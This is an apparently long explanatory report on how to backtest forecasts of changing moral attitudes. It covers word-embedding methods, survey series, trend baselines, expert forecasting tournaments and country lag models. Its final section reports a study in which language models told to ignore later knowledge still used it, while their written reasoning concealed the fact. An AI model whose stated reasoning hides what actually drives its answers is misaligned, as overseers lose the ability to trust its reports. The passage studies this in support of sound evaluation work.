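For periods before polling, some researchers try to infer moral attitudes from books and newspapers. Many use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They can make separate embeddings for each decade and see whether a word has moved closer to words of moral praise or blame.

In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) tracked the moral sentiment of words in English books from 1800 to 1999. They averaged the positions of words that a modern dictionary of moral terms lists as virtues, did the same for vices, and measured which average a given word was closer to. "Slavery" began near the border between the two and drifted toward vice, while "democracy" moved from vice to virtue.

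These results seem right, but they are poor evidence because we already know the history. The researchers therefore ran more formal checks using embeddings from the 1990s. When they left a word out of the lists of virtues and vices, the method classified it correctly 90 percent of the time. Its ratings of about 12,000 words had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant the words were. Its ratings of eight subjects, including abortion and gambling, had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of people in a 40-country Pew survey who called each subject acceptable. With only eight subjects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

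All of these checks concern a single period, and a method can rank words well in the 1990s without measuring change correctly. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record for checking their list of the words whose moral standing changed most. The word "gay," their example, once meant something like "spirited" and came to refer to homosexuality only in the 1930s, so changes in its moral standing over two centuries don't track attitudes toward one thing. The same problem arises when the meaning of a survey question changes.

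A second study measured moral concern instead of approval. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) calculated whether each of 84 words, such as "sister", "foreigner", "dog" and "river", was closer to words like "compassion" or to words like "indifference". On average, the words moved toward concern between the 1830s and the 1990s. Words for family scored highest and words for outsiders lowest, as one would expect from surveys about whom people care for. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for how positive the language was in general, and it appeared in two other collections of text. But it was modest, and the researchers warn that such measures do not strongly match people's reported beliefs over time.

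In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues started from the words people associate with a given word. Many people respond to "smoking" with words like "bad" or "addiction", which gives it a high score for moral relevance. The researchers trained a model to predict these scores from the way words appear in text, then applied it to American texts going back to the 1850s. Its predictions had correlations of about 0.67 with scores from modern word associations, and so explained a little under half of the variation.

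Ramezani and colleagues also tested their method against history. Countries and other parties to a conflict scored as more morally relevant and more negative in wartime than in peacetime, though the differences were small. This is a better check than one on modern words alone because it tests whether the scores change when they should, but it does not show that the method can measure how many people approved of something in 1880.

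All three methods measure published text, which publishers and editors selected. Many enslaved Americans were legally barred from learning to read, so they wrote few of the books in which the word "slavery" appears. Ramezani and colleagues note that the New York Times articles they used reflect a paper generally seen as leaning liberal. If the mix of authors changed, the language of books could shift without anyone changing their mind.

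For backtests, text measures seem good enough to suggest the direction of a large change over many decades. They don't give percentages, so a tester can't calculate an error in percentage points. If the forecaster is a language model, the test may also be circular, because a model that predicts how later books will use a word may have learned about books but very little about people who never wrote one.

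### Rules for building the series

A tester should use only survey rounds in which the question's wording, its answer options and the questions just before it are identical. The tester should also check the original questionnaires, because the survey's own documentation did not mention the dropped "should" for years. "Don't know" answers need a fixed rule because their number depends on how the survey is conducted. The GSS recorded 56 on same-sex relations in 2018, 9 in the 2021 web round and 58 in 2022. The simplest rule is to leave them out of every round.

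If a survey changes mode, the tester should look for a round that used both the old and new modes, preferably with random assignment, and use it to estimate how much the mode affects the answers. Without such a round, the tester must either end the series at the change or treat the later data as a new series. *From Face-to-Face to Push-to-Web* describes how difficult it was to separate real shifts in opinion from changes in method after Austria's social survey moved from interviews in 2018 to a mainly web-based design in 2023. A second survey that kept its mode, as Gallup did, can help show whether a sudden jump is real.

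Every outcome also needs error bounds. The 2024 figure on same-sex relations would be roughly 55 percent, plus or minus 3 points from sampling error alone, so forecasts of 53 and 58 percent would be too close to rank. Sampling error also limits how well any forecast can score. On a question with 1,500 answers and opinion evenly split, it adds between 1.7 and 3.3 to the expected squared error, depending on the survey's design. It could account for a good part of the 6.4 that Strimling and colleagues reported from their 2016 cutoff.

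Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove an error that affects a whole survey round. If a new survey mode makes respondents look 3 points more liberal on most questions, a forecaster who always predicts liberalization will seem skilled, and adding more questions from the same round will only make that skill look more certain.

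## Setting the baseline: simple trend rules and the record of social scientists

A tester needs baselines to judge whether a forecaster has any skill, because the same error can be a good or bad result. An error of 5 points is poor if opinion moved by 1 point and very good if opinion moved by 30.

### The rules

Suppose a survey has produced *n* evenly spaced results, from *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and the task is to predict the result *h* rounds after the last one.

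| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Last value ("no change") | *y*ₙ |
| Historical mean | (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n* |
| Linear trend | *a* + *b*(*n* + *h*), where *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line that best fits all the past results |
| Random walk with drift | *y*ₙ + *h*(*y*ₙ − *y*₁)/(*n* − 1) |

The historical mean works well for a series that fluctuates around a fixed level and badly for one that keeps moving in one direction. The last two rules extend the past trend, but from different starting points. The random walk with drift starts from the latest result and adds the average past change per round, so an unusually high final result raises the whole forecast. The fitted line gives that result much less weight.

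An autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model predicts each new value from recent values, recent changes and its own recent errors, using the weights that best fit past data. It needs many evenly spaced observations, so it suits monthly data better than the GSS.

A straight line through a rising percentage eventually passes 100. On the GSS question about same-sex relations, a line through the 1991 and 2018 figures (16 and 57 percent) reaches 100 percent in 2046. A tester can avoid this by extending the trend in the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share, which gives about 91 percent in 2046.

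### One series and three verdicts

The Implicit Association Test measures how much faster people sort words and pictures when, for example, "gay" shares a key with "bad" instead of "good". A score of zero means no difference in speed. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) report that the average American score for bias against gay people fell from 0.31 at the start of 2007 to 0.11 at the start of 2021. It was 0.12 at the end of 2024.

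Suppose a tester sets the cutoff at the start of 2021. The historical mean is about 0.21 if the decline was steady.

| Rule | Prediction for the end of 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Last value | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who expected the decline to continue at half its earlier speed would have predicted 0.08 and missed by 0.04. This forecast easily beats the historical mean and beats the random walk with drift by a fair margin, but its error is four times that of the last-value rule. A tester who reported only one comparison could call the forecast skilled or useless, depending on the baseline.

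The last-value rule is sometimes easier to beat. In the example from 2000, it did much worse than the line from 1991. The tester should therefore name the baselines before seeing the outcomes and report all of them.

### The forecasting tournaments of 2020

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested whether social scientists, who study why attitudes change, could forecast better than such rules. It ran two tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

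The organisers chose 12 monthly series for the United States. Three tracked support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and polarization, measured as the gap in presidential approval between the two parties' voters. Six covered bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the association of men with careers and women with family. Each of these had an explicit measure, based on what people report, and an implicit one, based on how fast they complete sorting tasks. The other three estimated life satisfaction, positive emotion, and negative emotion from Twitter posts.

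For the first tournament, teams received 39 months of data, ending in March 2020, and predicted every month from May 2020 to April 2021. Eighty-six teams submitted 359 forecasts, each covering one series. Six months later the organisers added data up to September 2020 and invited old and new teams to forecast the remaining six months, and 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts. The organisers registered the forecasts publicly in advance so that nobody could revise them. They also asked 802 members of the public to do the first task.

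On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public or the simple rules. The organisers simulated three rules: the historical mean, a random walk and a linear trend. They fitted the trend to a random stretch of the past data, to imitate somebody using the data without much thought. Even against the five best forecasts for each series, the linear trend had the smaller error about half the time.

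The results for attitudes were more varied.

| Series | More accurate than the public? | Beat all three rules, first tournament? | Beat all three rules, second tournament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each party | No | No | No |
| Racial bias (all four series) | No | No | Yes |
| Gender–career bias, explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender–career bias, implicit | Yes | No | Yes |

Party support was among the hardest subjects to forecast, even though its data came from many representative polls. Gender–career bias was among the easiest, with data from volunteers on a website. Poor measurement therefore doesn't explain which forecasts failed. Errors tended to be larger for series that had been more volatile in the past.

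The scientists did best on explicit bias against African Americans in the second tournament, where the simple rules' errors were 2.2 to 2.9 times as large as theirs. In the first tournament, they had overestimated this bias. The Forecasting Collaborative speculates that the movement following George Floyd's death changed attitudes just after the first forecasts. By the second tournament, teams could see that change in the data, so their success may reflect a sensible reading of recent figures more than insight into racial attitudes.

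Beating all three rules is a strict test, because nobody can know in advance which rule will do best on a given series. The scientists beat the average of the three rules on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. However, their error on polarization in the second tournament was about twice that of the linear trend.

The main accuracy score was also severe. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average error by the average change from one month to the next in the past data:

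MASE = average of |actual − predicted| ÷ average of |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁|

If a series usually moves by half a point a month, a forecast that misses by 1 point on average scores 2. The scientists scored worse than 1 on nine series in the first tournament and eight in the second. But the score divides the error of predictions up to a year ahead, during a pandemic, by the size of one-month changes that mostly came before it, so a score above 1 does not mean the last-value rule would have done better over the same year.

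### What the more accurate teams did

In the first tournament, forecasts that drew on past data were significantly better than the public's, but the roughly 42 percent that relied on theory or intuition alone were not. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, 62 percent of the top five teams across the 12 series were purely data-driven, compared with roughly half of all forecasts.

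Simpler statistical models also did better than complicated ones, and adding predictions about the course of the pandemic did not significantly help. Teams did better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

These differences were small. Strategies and team characteristics together explained about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the series being forecast explained far more. Only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second. A tester choosing a human expert to compare with a language model should therefore not assume that the winner of one tournament has lasting skill.

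New information helped more. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average MASE for the same six months fell from 2.54 for forecasts made in May to 1.99 for those made in the autumn. However, teams that updated their forecasts after seeing how their first predictions turned out did not do measurably better than teams that joined in November.

### Quick judgements by psychologists

The tournament teams had data and time to think, but experts often give predictions to journalists without either. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) collected 719 statements that psychologists had made in the media about the effects of the pandemic. Many concerned subjects outside the speaker's field and rested on intuition or analogy.

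In spring 2020, researchers asked 717 scientists from dozens of countries and 394 members of the American public whether various social and psychological measures would rise or fall in the United States. They compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change*, the researchers could reliably score only seven topics for the first group of scientists and ten for the second, including trust, traditionalism and political polarization. The evidence suggested that the scientists did no better than chance at predicting direction. Neither scientific training nor self-declared expertise in the topic improved accuracy.

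Six months later, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists to look back and judge how the same measures had changed, and their answers were again at about chance level. *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times* (Diep, 2025) found more mixed results among 644 Americans. Most correctly judged the direction of change for five of 13 subjects, including explicit prejudice and religiosity. On the other eight, the group did no better than chance or got the direction wrong.

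In a backtest on people, participants will already know the outcome of famous shifts such as the acceptance of same-sex marriage. But living through a period does not seem to teach people how more obscure measures moved, so those measures may be safer to use, provided that the participants have not read the research.

The scientists did show some awareness of their limits. In The Conversation's *The limits of expert judgment*, members of the research team report that scientists expressed less confidence than the public. But the public expected psychologists to predict social change better than most other groups.

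### Trend forecasts of bias, checked twice

Statistical forecasts can fail too. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have used data from Project Implicit, the volunteer website that also supplied the tournaments' bias scores, to track bias from 2007 onward. Their first report, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, covered the years to 2016. Explicit bias had fallen on all six subjects (sexual orientation, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight), and implicit bias had fallen on the first three.

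They used ARIMA models to forecast these trends. Data from 2016 to 2020 closely followed forecasts based on 2007 to 2015. Charlesworth and colleagues then compared forecasts based on data up to 2020 with the answers of 2.5 million new respondents from 2021 to 2024. The models had predicted that bias would fall or stay almost unchanged in all 12 series, but it rose in all of them.

| Series | Start of 2021 | Forecast for the end of 2024 | Actual, end of 2024 |
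|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality, implicit | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Race, implicit | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sexuality, explicit | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Race, explicit | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone, explicit | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Body weight, explicit | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The explicit scores are on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero means no preference. Most of the changes were small. For instance, the reported 108 percent rise in explicit skin-tone bias was 0.05 points, from a starting level close to zero.

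In these rounded figures, predicting no change from the start of 2021 is at least as accurate as the ARIMA model on all 12 series, with about half the average error. The no-change rule has a slight advantage because it starts just after the models' data end. The models were fitted to 14 years of data in which bias mostly fell, so they projected further declines.

The ARIMA models' uncertainty ranges were more reliable than their central predictions. Each range should contain the actual result with a chosen probability. In Charlesworth and colleagues' table, an average of 82 percent of the monthly results across the 12 series fell inside the 80 percent range and about 98 percent fell inside the 95 percent range, although they describe most of the trends as falling outside the 80 percent ranges. These figures are only weak evidence that the ranges were right, since consecutive months resemble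 each other and the same events may have moved all 12 series.

The ranges are also too wide to rule out much. In the updated forecast for explicit bias against gay people, the 95 percent range includes both a society that is already neutral and one where the bias doubles within 27 years. A single number hides that uncertainty, so forecasters in a good backtest should also give ranges.

Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity and political hostility together reversed the trends, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after the fact. Their volunteers are not a representative sample, although the researchers weighted them to keep the mix of age, race, gender, education and politics constant. But the reversal in attitudes toward gay people fits the decline in Gallup's polls and the GSS.

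### From one year to several decades

The tournaments are good evidence that training in social science does not make people good at predicting the next year, but much weaker evidence about the next 20 years. In Rosenfeld's analysis, the average GSS attitude moved by 0.34 points a year, while a typical survey round has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. One year of change at that rate is almost undetectable, but 20 years would add up to nearly 7 points. A forecaster who understood slow moral change perfectly could therefore look no better than the last-value rule over 12 months.

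Strimling and colleagues' results support this. Their argument method clearly beat the trend projection over eight years but barely beat it over two. Even allowing for hindsight, this suggests that the advantage of a theory of moral change is clearer over longer periods.

The pandemic makes it harder still to generalize because it disturbed many of the series at once, and the Forecasting Collaborative accepts that scientists might do better in normal times. All 12 series also cover the same year in the same country, so they are not 12 independent tests. Only some of them, such as racial bias, are close to moral opinion. A change in which party people plan to vote for may have nothing to do with their moral views.

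On the other hand, while a period of decades gives real trends time to emerge, it also gives them time to end and leaves room for more shocks like the one in 2020. The ARIMA forecasts of bias passed one check and failed the next, and each check covered only about four years. In Gallup's polls, support for the death penalty nearly doubled between 1966 and 1994, then fell most of the way back.

The hardest baseline to beat therefore depends on the horizon. For forecasts of one to four years, it will often be the last observed value. For forecasts of ten years or more, a forecaster should also have to beat the trend, and the test should include periods in which the trend broke, because otherwise a language model could pass by extending the trend line.

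## Using early-adopting countries, regions and groups as predictors

The simple trend rules use only a series' own past. A forecaster can also find the countries, regions or groups that changed first and predict that others will follow after a lag. If Swedes accepted homosexuality before the British did, Sweden's past may be a rough guide to Britain's future, including turns that don't yet show in Britain's own trend.

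The basic model is

*B*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *A*ₜ₋ₖ + error

Here *A* is the share of people holding a view in the leading place, *B* is the share in the following place, and *k* is the lag in years. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, *B* equals the value *A* had *k* years earlier.

*The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (Poushter and Kent, 2020) reports Pew surveys that asked people in many countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden, 86 percent said yes in 2007 and 94 percent in 2019. In the United Kingdom, 71 percent said yes in 2007 and 86 percent in 2019, so Britain reached Sweden's 2007 level 12 years later. With *k* = 12, the model matches Britain's 2019 figure exactly and predicts 94 percent for Britain in 2031. A no-change forecast from 2007 would have missed the 2019 figure by 15 points.

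The lag is uncertain. France reached 86 percent in 2011, which suggests a lag of four years, but it fell to 77 percent in 2013 and was back at 86 percent in 2019, which suggests a lag of 12 years. Pew interviewed about 1,100 people per country in 2019, so a sampling error of 3 points would not be unusual, and British opinion takes more than two years to change that much.

### Why others might follow

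The best-known reason to expect countries to follow one another comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. In *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart (2018) argues that unusually high economic and physical security leads people to worry less about survival and conformity and care more about free choice, gender equality and tolerance of outsiders, which Welzel calls emancipative values. The shift happens between generations, and *Cultural Evolution* describes long lags before it transforms a society, because a society's history also shapes its values. On this theory, Poland would follow Sweden because it became secure later, even if Poles paid no attention to Sweden.

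Poushter and Kent's data fit the theory in one respect. Across 34 countries, acceptance of homosexuality correlated with income per person (r = 0.71). But this compares different countries at one time, so it doesn't show that a country becomes more accepting as it gets richer.

In *Exploring the Unknown*, written before the World Values Survey's 2005–06 round, Inglehart and Welzel also predicted where each country would fall on a two-dimensional cultural map. They first tested their model on 80 societies in the 1999–2001 round, whose results they already had. On average, a society's predicted and actual positions fell within a circle covering less than 2 percent of the map. This is a good result for predicting where countries stand, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict change, because countries start so far apart that a model can place most of them correctly without predicting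 any movement.

Researchers have tracked leaders and followers among American states for longer. The political scientist Jack Walker began this work in 1969, and his data set, *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States*, records when each of 48 states started each of 85 programs. Wikisum's *The diffusion of innovations among the American states*, a set of old graduate-student notes, describes Walker's model as a tree in which a few regional leaders compete with and copy one another, and the other states branch off from the leader in their region.

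Walker gave each state a single innovation score. Gray (1973) objected that the order in which states adopted laws varied greatly between policy areas. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), such criticism largely ended attempts to treat innovativeness as a general trait of a state. The same caution applies to forecasting moral opinion, since a country that led on divorce may not lead on euthanasia.

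*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) uses a much larger dataset of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Neither population nor income predicted which states tended to adopt policies early. California was first most often, but Connecticut also ranked near the top, and Texas and Florida were in the middle.

They had more success predicting which states would follow. For each state that had not yet passed a law, they measured how much more often similar states had adopted it than chance would explain. For example, if 16 states have a law and 5 of them are among the 15 states nearest to a given state, the measure is about 0. If 10 of them are, it is almost 1. They built the same measure for states with similar voters and for states controlled by the same party, so the coefficients are comparable.

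DellaVigna and Kim estimated how strongly adoption of a law by other US states predicts that a state will adopt it too. In the 1970s, the coefficient was 0.36 for adoption by nearby states and 0.10 for adoption by states that voted similarly. By the 2010s, the coefficient for nearby states was 0.42, while the one for similar voting had risen to 0.48. For a state where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, adoption by other states under that party's control had a coefficient of 0.64. DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a law first passed in California. Under the 1990s pattern, it spread mostly through the West. Under the 2010s pattern, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, and was less likely to reach Utah or Arizona. A forecaster who had relied on the older data would have given too much weight to geography.

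Groups within one country can also be leaders. Baldassarri and Park's *Was There a Culture War* compared Democrats and Republicans on 78 issues between 1972 and 2016. Supporters of both parties became more liberal on a wide range of moral issues, and Democrats moved first. In the late 1980s, for example, about half of each group favoured laws against job discrimination toward gay people. Support among Democrats rose in the 1990s, and Republicans began to catch up late in that decade. By 2012 the gap had nearly closed, and four-fifths of the public favoured such laws.

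Baldassarri and Park explain this with S-shaped curves. A new view spreads slowly at first, then quickly as people pick it up from one another, then slowly again once few are left to persuade. If one group's curve runs some years behind another's, the gap between them widens before it narrows, so a widening gap does not by itself refute a lag model. Baldassarri and Park also note that some people may never adopt the new view, in which case the gap never fully closes.

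### Where others did not follow

The largest study of whether countries' values are converging found that they had grown further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how spread out those averages were in each round. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on whether prostitution is, 61 percent on whether euthanasia is, and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

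Jackson and Medvedev had data from only 11 countries for the first round in their analysis of which countries resemble one another, so differences between that round and the last could partly reflect a change in which countries took part. They therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries' values were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Like all such comparisons, this one assumes that the questions measure the same attitudes in every country.

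A lag model would predict some of this divergence. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Canada's average on the homosexuality question rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in the same period, and Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap grew by half, but Hong Kong ended close to where Canada had started. A forecast that Hong Kong would be 20 years behind Canada would therefore have missed by 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a forecast of no change.

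A lag model can't explain countries that move in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in its latest, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32 to 49 percent. Jackson and Medvedev found that emancipative values became more common in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about level in Asia and Africa. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, suggests that societies have moved together more on ordinary rules of behaviour, so whether a lag model works may depend on the kind of norm.

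Pew's surveys also include countries where liberalization stalled or reversed. Between 2002 and 2019, acceptance of homosexuality fell from 22 to 14 percent in Russia and from 21 to 13 percent in Lebanon. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) found that views of divorce had softened since 2013 in half of the 22 countries with data for both years. The share calling divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59 to 30 percent in Kenya but rose from 53 to 65 percent in India, mostly because women's answers changed.

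American Republicans are a clear example of a group that followed an early adopter and then reversed. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that more than half of Democrats have supported same-sex marriage since 2004. Republican support reached 55 percent in 2021, 17 years later. A forecaster who fixed the lag at 17 years in 2021 would have predicted majority Republican support from then on, because Democratic support never fell back below half. By 2026, Gallup found that Republican support was 37 percent, at least 13 points below the forecast, while Democratic support was still 87 percent.

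### How leaders come to look better than they are

It is easy to make the mistake of choosing the leader after seeing the outcome. With 20 possible leaders and lags from 1 to 15 years, there are 300 combinations, and some will fit well by luck. Any two rising series will also correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Choosing a leader using only the data available at the cutoff is much harder. In Pew's 2007 survey, 83 percent of respondents in both the Czech Republic and France said society should accept homosexuality, so the Czech Republic would have been a sensible leader for its region. By 2019 the Czech figure was 59 percent, although part of the drop may be due to Pew's switch there from telephone to face-to-face interviews.

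Calling a country a "leader" assumes that others will move in the same direction. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries' values were further from the global median than poorer countries' were. From the same survey results up to the cutoff, a forecaster who expects the world to converge on the richer countries' values would call those countries early adopters, while one who doesn't would call them outliers.

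Forecasters can also easily mistake a common cause for influence. If rising wealth changes opinion and two countries grow richer ten years apart, past opinion in the first may predict future opinion in the second even if neither country affects the other. The prediction will stop working if growth stalls in the second country, and its success until then is no evidence that people there found the first country's arguments convincing.

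A partial check is to add the follower's own past and the likely common causes, *X*, to the model:

*B*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *A*ₜ₋ₖ + *c* × *B*ₜ₋ₖ + *d* × *X*ₜ₋ₖ + error

If *b* drops to about zero, the leader adds nothing to what the other terms already predict. DellaVigna and Kim ran a similar check by accounting for voters' policy views and migration between states. The coefficients for geography and demographics fell by nearly half, while the one for party control hardly changed. They still do not interpret their main estimates as causal, because a shared lobbyist might lead neighbouring states to pass the same law.

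The other trap is Galton's problem, named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* explains that societies with common ancestors inherit many of the same customs, which Galton saw as copies of one original, not separate results of the same cause. Neighbours also borrow customs from each other. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* notes that researchers still usually treat each nation as a separate data point. The effective sample size is smaller than the number of countries, so a tester who treats them this way will count one success several times.

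Jackson and Medvedev checked for this by grouping countries within continents and, separately, by adjusting for the distance between them, and the divergence remained. They also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike, with the association between geographic closeness and similarity in values rising from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Countries that lead their region may therefore be better predictors than countries that lead globally, but the countries that follow them are also less independent.

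### Scoring the Swedish example fairly

A fair test fixes the leader, the lag and the list of possible followers before the holdout period, and scores every place on the list, including those that never followed. Suppose a tester in 2007 had named Sweden as the leader because it had the highest acceptance in Pew's survey, and had guessed a lag of 12 years. The forecast for every other country in 2019 would be Sweden's 2007 figure, 86 percent. Pew has figures for both years from 19 other countries, not counting three where it changed the survey mode.

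| Country | 2007 | 2019 | Error of the Swedish forecast | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 71% | 86% | 0 | 15 |
| Canada | 70% | 85% | 1 | 15 |
| United States | 49% | 72% | 14 | 23 |
| Japan | 49% | 68% | 18 | 19 |
| South Korea | 18% | 44% | 42 | 26 |
| Poland | 45% | 47% | 39 | 2 |
| Russia | 20% | 14% | 72 | 6 |
| Mean absolute error, all 19 | | | 35 | 10 |

Over the full list of countries, the same rule is far worse than predicting no change, although it seemed to fit Britain perfectly. It was always unreasonable to expect Russia to catch up with Sweden in 12 years. A milder rule predicts that each country will close the same fraction of its gap with Sweden's 2007 level. Even if the tester picks the best fraction with hindsight, about 13 percent, the average error only falls to 8.7 points, from 9.9 when predicting no change.

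A tester in 2007 would also have had little reason to expect countries to catch up. Pew surveyed 19 countries (a slightly different list) in both 2002 and 2007. Acceptance fell in 10, rose in 8 and stayed the same in one, though many of these changes were within sampling error.

The rule does well if the tester limits it in advance to Western Europe, Canada and the United States. Its average error over the six countries that qualify is 3 points, compared with 11 for a prediction of no change. Inglehart's theory would have given the tester a reason to choose these countries, since all six were rich. But they are close allies and trading partners with much shared history, so their results are far from independent. The method seems most useful for predicting that similar places will follow a nearby early adopter, and the tester should have to say beforehand which places count as similar.

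### Being first for other reasons

A place can consistently adopt views before others do without having better reasons for them. In Inglehart's theory, early adopters lead because they became rich and safe first. Security might help people think more carefully about morality, or it might just make tolerance easier, and a lag model would fit equally well either way.

Party politics can matter more than local need in determining which American states adopt a policy first. DellaVigna and Kim studied the recent expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government paid nearly the whole cost of the expansion. A state's Republican vote share predicted very accurately how late it would join, even though Republican states had more people who stood to benefit.

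Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) reports that critics similarly object to crediting a state for quickly adopting a new idea regardless of its merits. For instance, a forecaster who took Indiana as the leader on compulsory sterilization would have correctly predicted that other states would follow.

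## Keeping later knowledge out of a modern language model

A trend line or a lag model uses only the numbers the tester enters, so the tester can leave out later data. That doesn't work with a modern language model, because its training text already covers the years it has to predict. Information about the outcome then inflates the model's score, a problem called look-ahead bias.

Suppose a tester tells a modern model that the year is 1990 and asks what share of Americans will call same-sex relations "not wrong at all" in 2018. The model's training text includes much of what people wrote about the issue up to 1990, but also later survey results, coverage of the 2015 Supreme Court ruling, and many essays on why opinion changed so fast. Telling the model that it is 1990 doesn't remove the later material. If the model answers 55 percent, close to the actual 57, the tester can't tell whether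 it reasoned from opinion in 1990 or recalled what happened later.

The leak need not involve the survey figure itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that later events shape both the outcome and the text people write afterward, so a model can pick up the answer from text that never mentions the question. They describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

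forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete recall). In the example from 2000, a straight line from 1973 put the 2020 share at about 42 percent, and the delayed figure was 62. If a model would have forecast 42 without leakage, a leak that pulls it halfway to the outcome (*w* = 0.5) raises the forecast to 52. This cuts the error by half, from 20 points to 10, but cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 400 to 100.

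### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is simulated ignorance, or telling a model to ignore what it knows after a date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good enough substitute for true ignorance, where the model never had that knowledge. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, on subjects such as politics, business and technology. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have picked up the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date by which none of the questions had resolved.

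Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both groups of questions. It closed only 48 percent of the gap overall, with 91 percent closed on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. That would be a problem for backtests of moral change, because the best-known shifts in moral opinion were also heavily covered.

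They then asked the models to write out their reasoning and checked it for references to later events. Under the cutoff instruction, 98.8 percent of the reasoning from "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contained no such reference, compared with 98.2 percent for the other models. Yet the forecasts benefited from later knowledge, and the gap was larger for the reasoning models (0.097 against 0.067, or 0.086 against 0.064 when the prompt did not ask for reasoning). In one case, a model started from a roughly 10 to 20 percent chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, based on past wars, and ended at 4 percent. There was no ceasefire. A reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the extra confidence came from further thought or from memory.

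The comparison between the two groups of questions is weaker because the second group lies further ahead. The first group had resolved by spring 2024, and the second resolved in roughly 2025, so a forecaster who knew nothing after 2022 would find the second group harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their predictions soon after each question opened, with up-to-date knowledge, so their scores don't rule out this difference in difficulty.

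The same study avoids this problem with a natural experiment that compares two models on the same questions. GPT-5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has one of January 2025, so questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. General ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21) on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. Some of the advantage may have come from knowing background news from late 2024 rather than the outcomes themselves, but the models had been instructed to use neither.

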